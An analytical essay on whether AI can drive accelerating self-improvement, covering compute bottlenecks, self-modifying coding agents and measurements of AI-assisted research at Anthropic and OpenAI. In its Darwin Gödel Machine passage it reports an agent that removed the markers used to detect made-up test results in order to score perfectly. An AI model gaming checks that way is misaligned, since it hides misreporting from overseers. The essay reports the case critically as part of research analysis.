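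Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models and most of the rest for experiments. With the same computers, a larger AI workforce might just accumulate untested ideas, or it might choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

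According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's 2025 report on automating AI research and other studies of past software progress find that better software doesn't speed up its own improvement enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Sustaining it would take another feedback loop, such as AI systems that add to the research effort. Eth and Davidson tried to write down how people, AI systems and experiments combine, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what form this relationship takes, because it depends on how AI and human researchers differ.

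Computing could also limit which improvements the AI can use. Software has improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some improvements may be useful only at a scale that the AI doesn't have enough computing to reach. One reply is that researchers looked for improvements suited to large models because they expected more computing every year. An AI with a fixed supply would have reason to look for improvements that work at a smaller scale.

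An improver that is good at only some parts of the work may produce only a spurt of growth. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues report a possible sign of this from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more.

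### Whether present systems are above the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They calculate that, with r at 1, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the shortfall is probably larger.

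At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, rather than by 2 as assumed in the growth model. With fixed inputs, each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the last, as with r = 0.7 in the original model. AI progress hasn't slowed in this way because its inputs have grown. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

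The 9% is also an average, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, each would have added about 15%, which is enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. In the METR note, two of them describe the calibration as a loose first draft and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

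The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next systems more capable. This loop is slower than improving software, but it could still bring the total above the threshold, as the delayed neutrons did in Chicago.

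## Checking the estimate against AI systems that help build AI

The running calculation allows a project 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a real training run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks how much computation goes into AI systems, gives roughly that figure for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A year later, Epoch still listed it as the largest known run. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP equals 2 × 10^14 such runs.

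Developers have probably done larger training runs since, because the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and lower the required gain only to 4 × 10^13. The developers of the systems that now do part of AI research haven't published how much computation they used for training. But even a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4 would have used 12 orders of magnitude less than the anchor.

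Evolution's total includes all its failures, so a fair comparison should also include the engineers' failures and perhaps their thinking. The table gives rough figures, based on the assumptions that final training runs take a tenth of a company's research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, and that ten companies do equal amounts of research. The other assumptions are that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that researchers work 2,000 hours a year, and that 100 billion people have lived for 30 years on average.

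| Computation counted | FLOP | Anchor divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Researchers' thinking, over 100,000 working years | 7 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| All research computing at ten companies | 5 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^12 |
| The thinking of everyone who has ever lived | 10^35 | 10^6 |

Even at the highest estimate for the brain, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the computation in the researchers' thinking would be more than seven orders of magnitude below the anchor. By any of these estimates, engineers used far less computation to build present AI systems than evolution used to produce humans.

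### What the systems inherited

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its training starts with products of the search that the anchor measures. A student who learns calculus in a year isn't a hundred times better at mathematical discovery than the people who took a century to work it out. Similarly, training a language model takes little compute partly because learning a result is easier than discovering it.

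Culture adds almost nothing to C, since all human thinking comes to about a millionth of the anchor. Repeating that thinking would still take far more computation than a project could manage. If engineers already had a human-level brain design but had to regenerate human knowledge by letting simulated people think, they would need 200 million times as much computation as Grok 4's training took. They can avoid this by using existing text.

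Engineers also searched for the design. They chose the kind of network, the training method and the data, and rejected the designs that failed. Their thinking adds little to the computation, but it came from brains that evolution had already produced.

An estimate for a project that starts today can take human text and engineers as given, because every such project has them. It can account for them by lowering f, the fraction of evolution's search that engineers must repeat. An estimate for a search with no human examples can't lower f for this reason. An estimate would also count the text twice if it lowered f because human text is available and then cited how little compute language models need as proof that the search itself is 10^14 times more efficient.

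In the middle case, a factor of 20,000 to two billion was still needed after accounting for better proposals. Inheritance, gradient descent and the engineers' ideas have together supplied a factor of that kind for whatever abilities present systems have. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. If inheritance lowered f to a thousandth, for example, gradient descent and the engineers' ideas would have had to supply the remaining factor of 20 to two million.

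Inheritance also helps less as a system approaches the limits of what people know. A model can learn existing methods of AI design from text, but a seed AI has to find methods that nobody has written down, and it must run trials to find them.

Cotra's forecast shows how much the efficiency of learning matters. Astral Codex Ten reports that she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200%. Hardware and algorithms together increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. By contrast, using only a plausible anchor based on the human brain would hardly have changed her dates. Effective computation takes about 14 years to grow by a factor of 2 × 10^14 at the faster rate, compared with 26 at the slower one. But these efficiency gains are for systems that learn from human data, so the 14 years isn't a forecast for a project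 that has to repeat evolution without such data.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

A few experiments test self-modification directly. In the *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, later improvers did better on average than the first, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they did worse.

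This is a small but direct example of self-improvement requiring a minimum ability, since the same loop improved itself with GPT-4 and made itself worse with another model. GPT-4 was capable enough for one successful self-modification, but a few rounds on small tasks can't show that the gains would have continued. The loop also never changed the language model, which produced all the new ideas.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, ran for longer. It begins with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run code. The system picks an agent from an archive, gives it a record of tasks it failed, and prompts it to change its own code. It then tests the altered agent and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code.

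The first agent solved 20% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in language model fees.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so the improver never got better. Its best score was about 39%. So about 11 of the 30 points gained in the full experiment depended on improving the improver. A version without the archive reached only about 23%, and people had designed the archive and the rule for choosing from it. People also chose the benchmark and the language model, which the agents couldn't change.

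Results from 80 rounds are better evidence about whether gains continue than results from a few. They could still be a false positive if the gains are confined to the benchmark, or if they stop once the agent has made the best use of its fixed model. The researchers also found a cruder false positive. When they tried to stop an agent from making up the results of tests it hadn't run, one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results.

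Changing the language model has raised SWE-bench scores more than rewriting the agent did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. An agent's self-modification matters less to the estimate if companies can get a larger gain by training a new model for the agent.

Successors to the system have changed how it chooses and edits agents. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor predictor of theirs. Choosing the agent that codes best may therefore not be the best way to get better agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure that makes the modifications, and tests it on work other than coding, such as reviewing papers. This is a harder test, because in the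 original system getting better at coding also made an agent better suited to editing code. Even in *Hyperagents*, the agents change only the program around the language model, not the model itself.

### AI research inside the companies

Language models can also help to train their successors, which the definition of a seed AI allows. For example, Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still decided what most of that code should do.

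At each release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. Claude can make a single improvement to a training program. If this ability didn't help with real AI development, its test score would rise, but Anthropic's next models would take as much effort to train as before.

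In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is evidence that agents can do substantial work without human help once someone has defined the task, but the imperfect transfer is also what we would expect if the gain were confined to one benchmark.

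Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher at every step would therefore correct some bad decisions but also override many good ones.

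In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90%, but it did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

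So by Anthropic's measure, Claude is below the threshold for making gains without human help. Leading 26% of the work also doesn't mean producing 26% of the progress. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could raise this figure, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could lower it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in how they rated the help they had received could bias the result.

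Human help is easy to overlook in such figures. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes an Anthropic study in which, by August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people. If the agents' hours include the waiting, they did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each human hour. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, though one would expect a fall if the need for human help were disappearing.

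OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported similar progress with similar limits. The company said it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

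OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025. But the company had far more computing power by then, so some of the increase would have happened without better agents. None of these counts measures whether the experiments led to better models. If agents finished more tasks but researchers rejected the results, the counts would rise without any gain in AI ability.

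### How much faster research goes

The threshold at which gains start to accelerate depends on the pace of research as a whole. Published estimates of AI's contribution range from 1.4 to 12 times, mainly because they measure different things.

The easiest method is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed users about how AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work, and expected the change in speed to be larger than the change in value. Respondents estimated that the tools had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. A controlled experiment would be better but has become difficult to run. In a trial with software developers, METR (2026) found that a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing these developers probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was. Some who did take part used several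 agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. Assuming a line of code is as good as it used to be, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

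METR then examined progress across a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff to compare how quickly Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

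| What someone measured | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic |
| Staff's own estimate with the newest internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | The Indian Express |
| Speed of work, median in METR's survey | 3 times | METR |
| Value of work, medians in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
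| Pace of the whole company's progress in AI ability | 1.9 times | METR |

The twelvefold figure came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if every answer were accurate, twelve times as much individual output wouldn't mean twelve times as much progress. Anthropic says its staff now have more ideas than the company can pursue and human code review has become a bottleneck.

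METR's wider estimate, which allowed for more sources of error, was that the pace had risen by a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share. If the share applies to the increase above the old rate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times that rate.

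The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. But the estimate could soon be too low if companies automate more research tasks.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

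Anthropic's own published estimates have been lower than METR's because METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more but did not find a sustained twofold acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7 times.

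CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. People who follow only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late. But other groups can't easily reproduce a result that depends on unreleased models. If the acceleration was an accident of which models METR included, it should weaken as Anthropic releases more of its models and other groups test them.

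METR has disputed Anthropic's reading of the evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR criticized the report for drawing on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the company's public August report understated the acceleration already under way.

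### Faster progress with growing inputs

A doubling of the pace is not enough to pass the threshold of accelerating gains, because that threshold assumes fixed numbers of people and chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but it is still unclear how much of the progress depends on computation continuing to grow at its usual rate. If Anthropic's computing and staff stopped growing, its progress could keep accelerating, or it could slow down within a few rounds, which would make the observed doubling a false positive.

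No company has run that test. OpenAI nearly ran it by accident in August 2026, when it tightened its security restrictions on experiments with its Astra model. The computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing to other models. The episode shows how quickly researchers find other uses for spare computing, but it doesn't show what AI could achieve with a fixed supply.

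METR's figure can still serve as a rough check on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which required each point on the capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. If AI doubled productivity over the 16 points they considered, instead of quadrupling it, each point added only about 4.4%. The comparison is loose, since a company's pace differs from a researcher's productivity and Anthropic's index isn't identical to the public one. On these figures, software improvement alone falls well short of sustaining its own acceleration.

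METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation extends a measured speedup to a stage in which AI works without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly through AI assisting people, and METR concluded, according to McCandlish, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.
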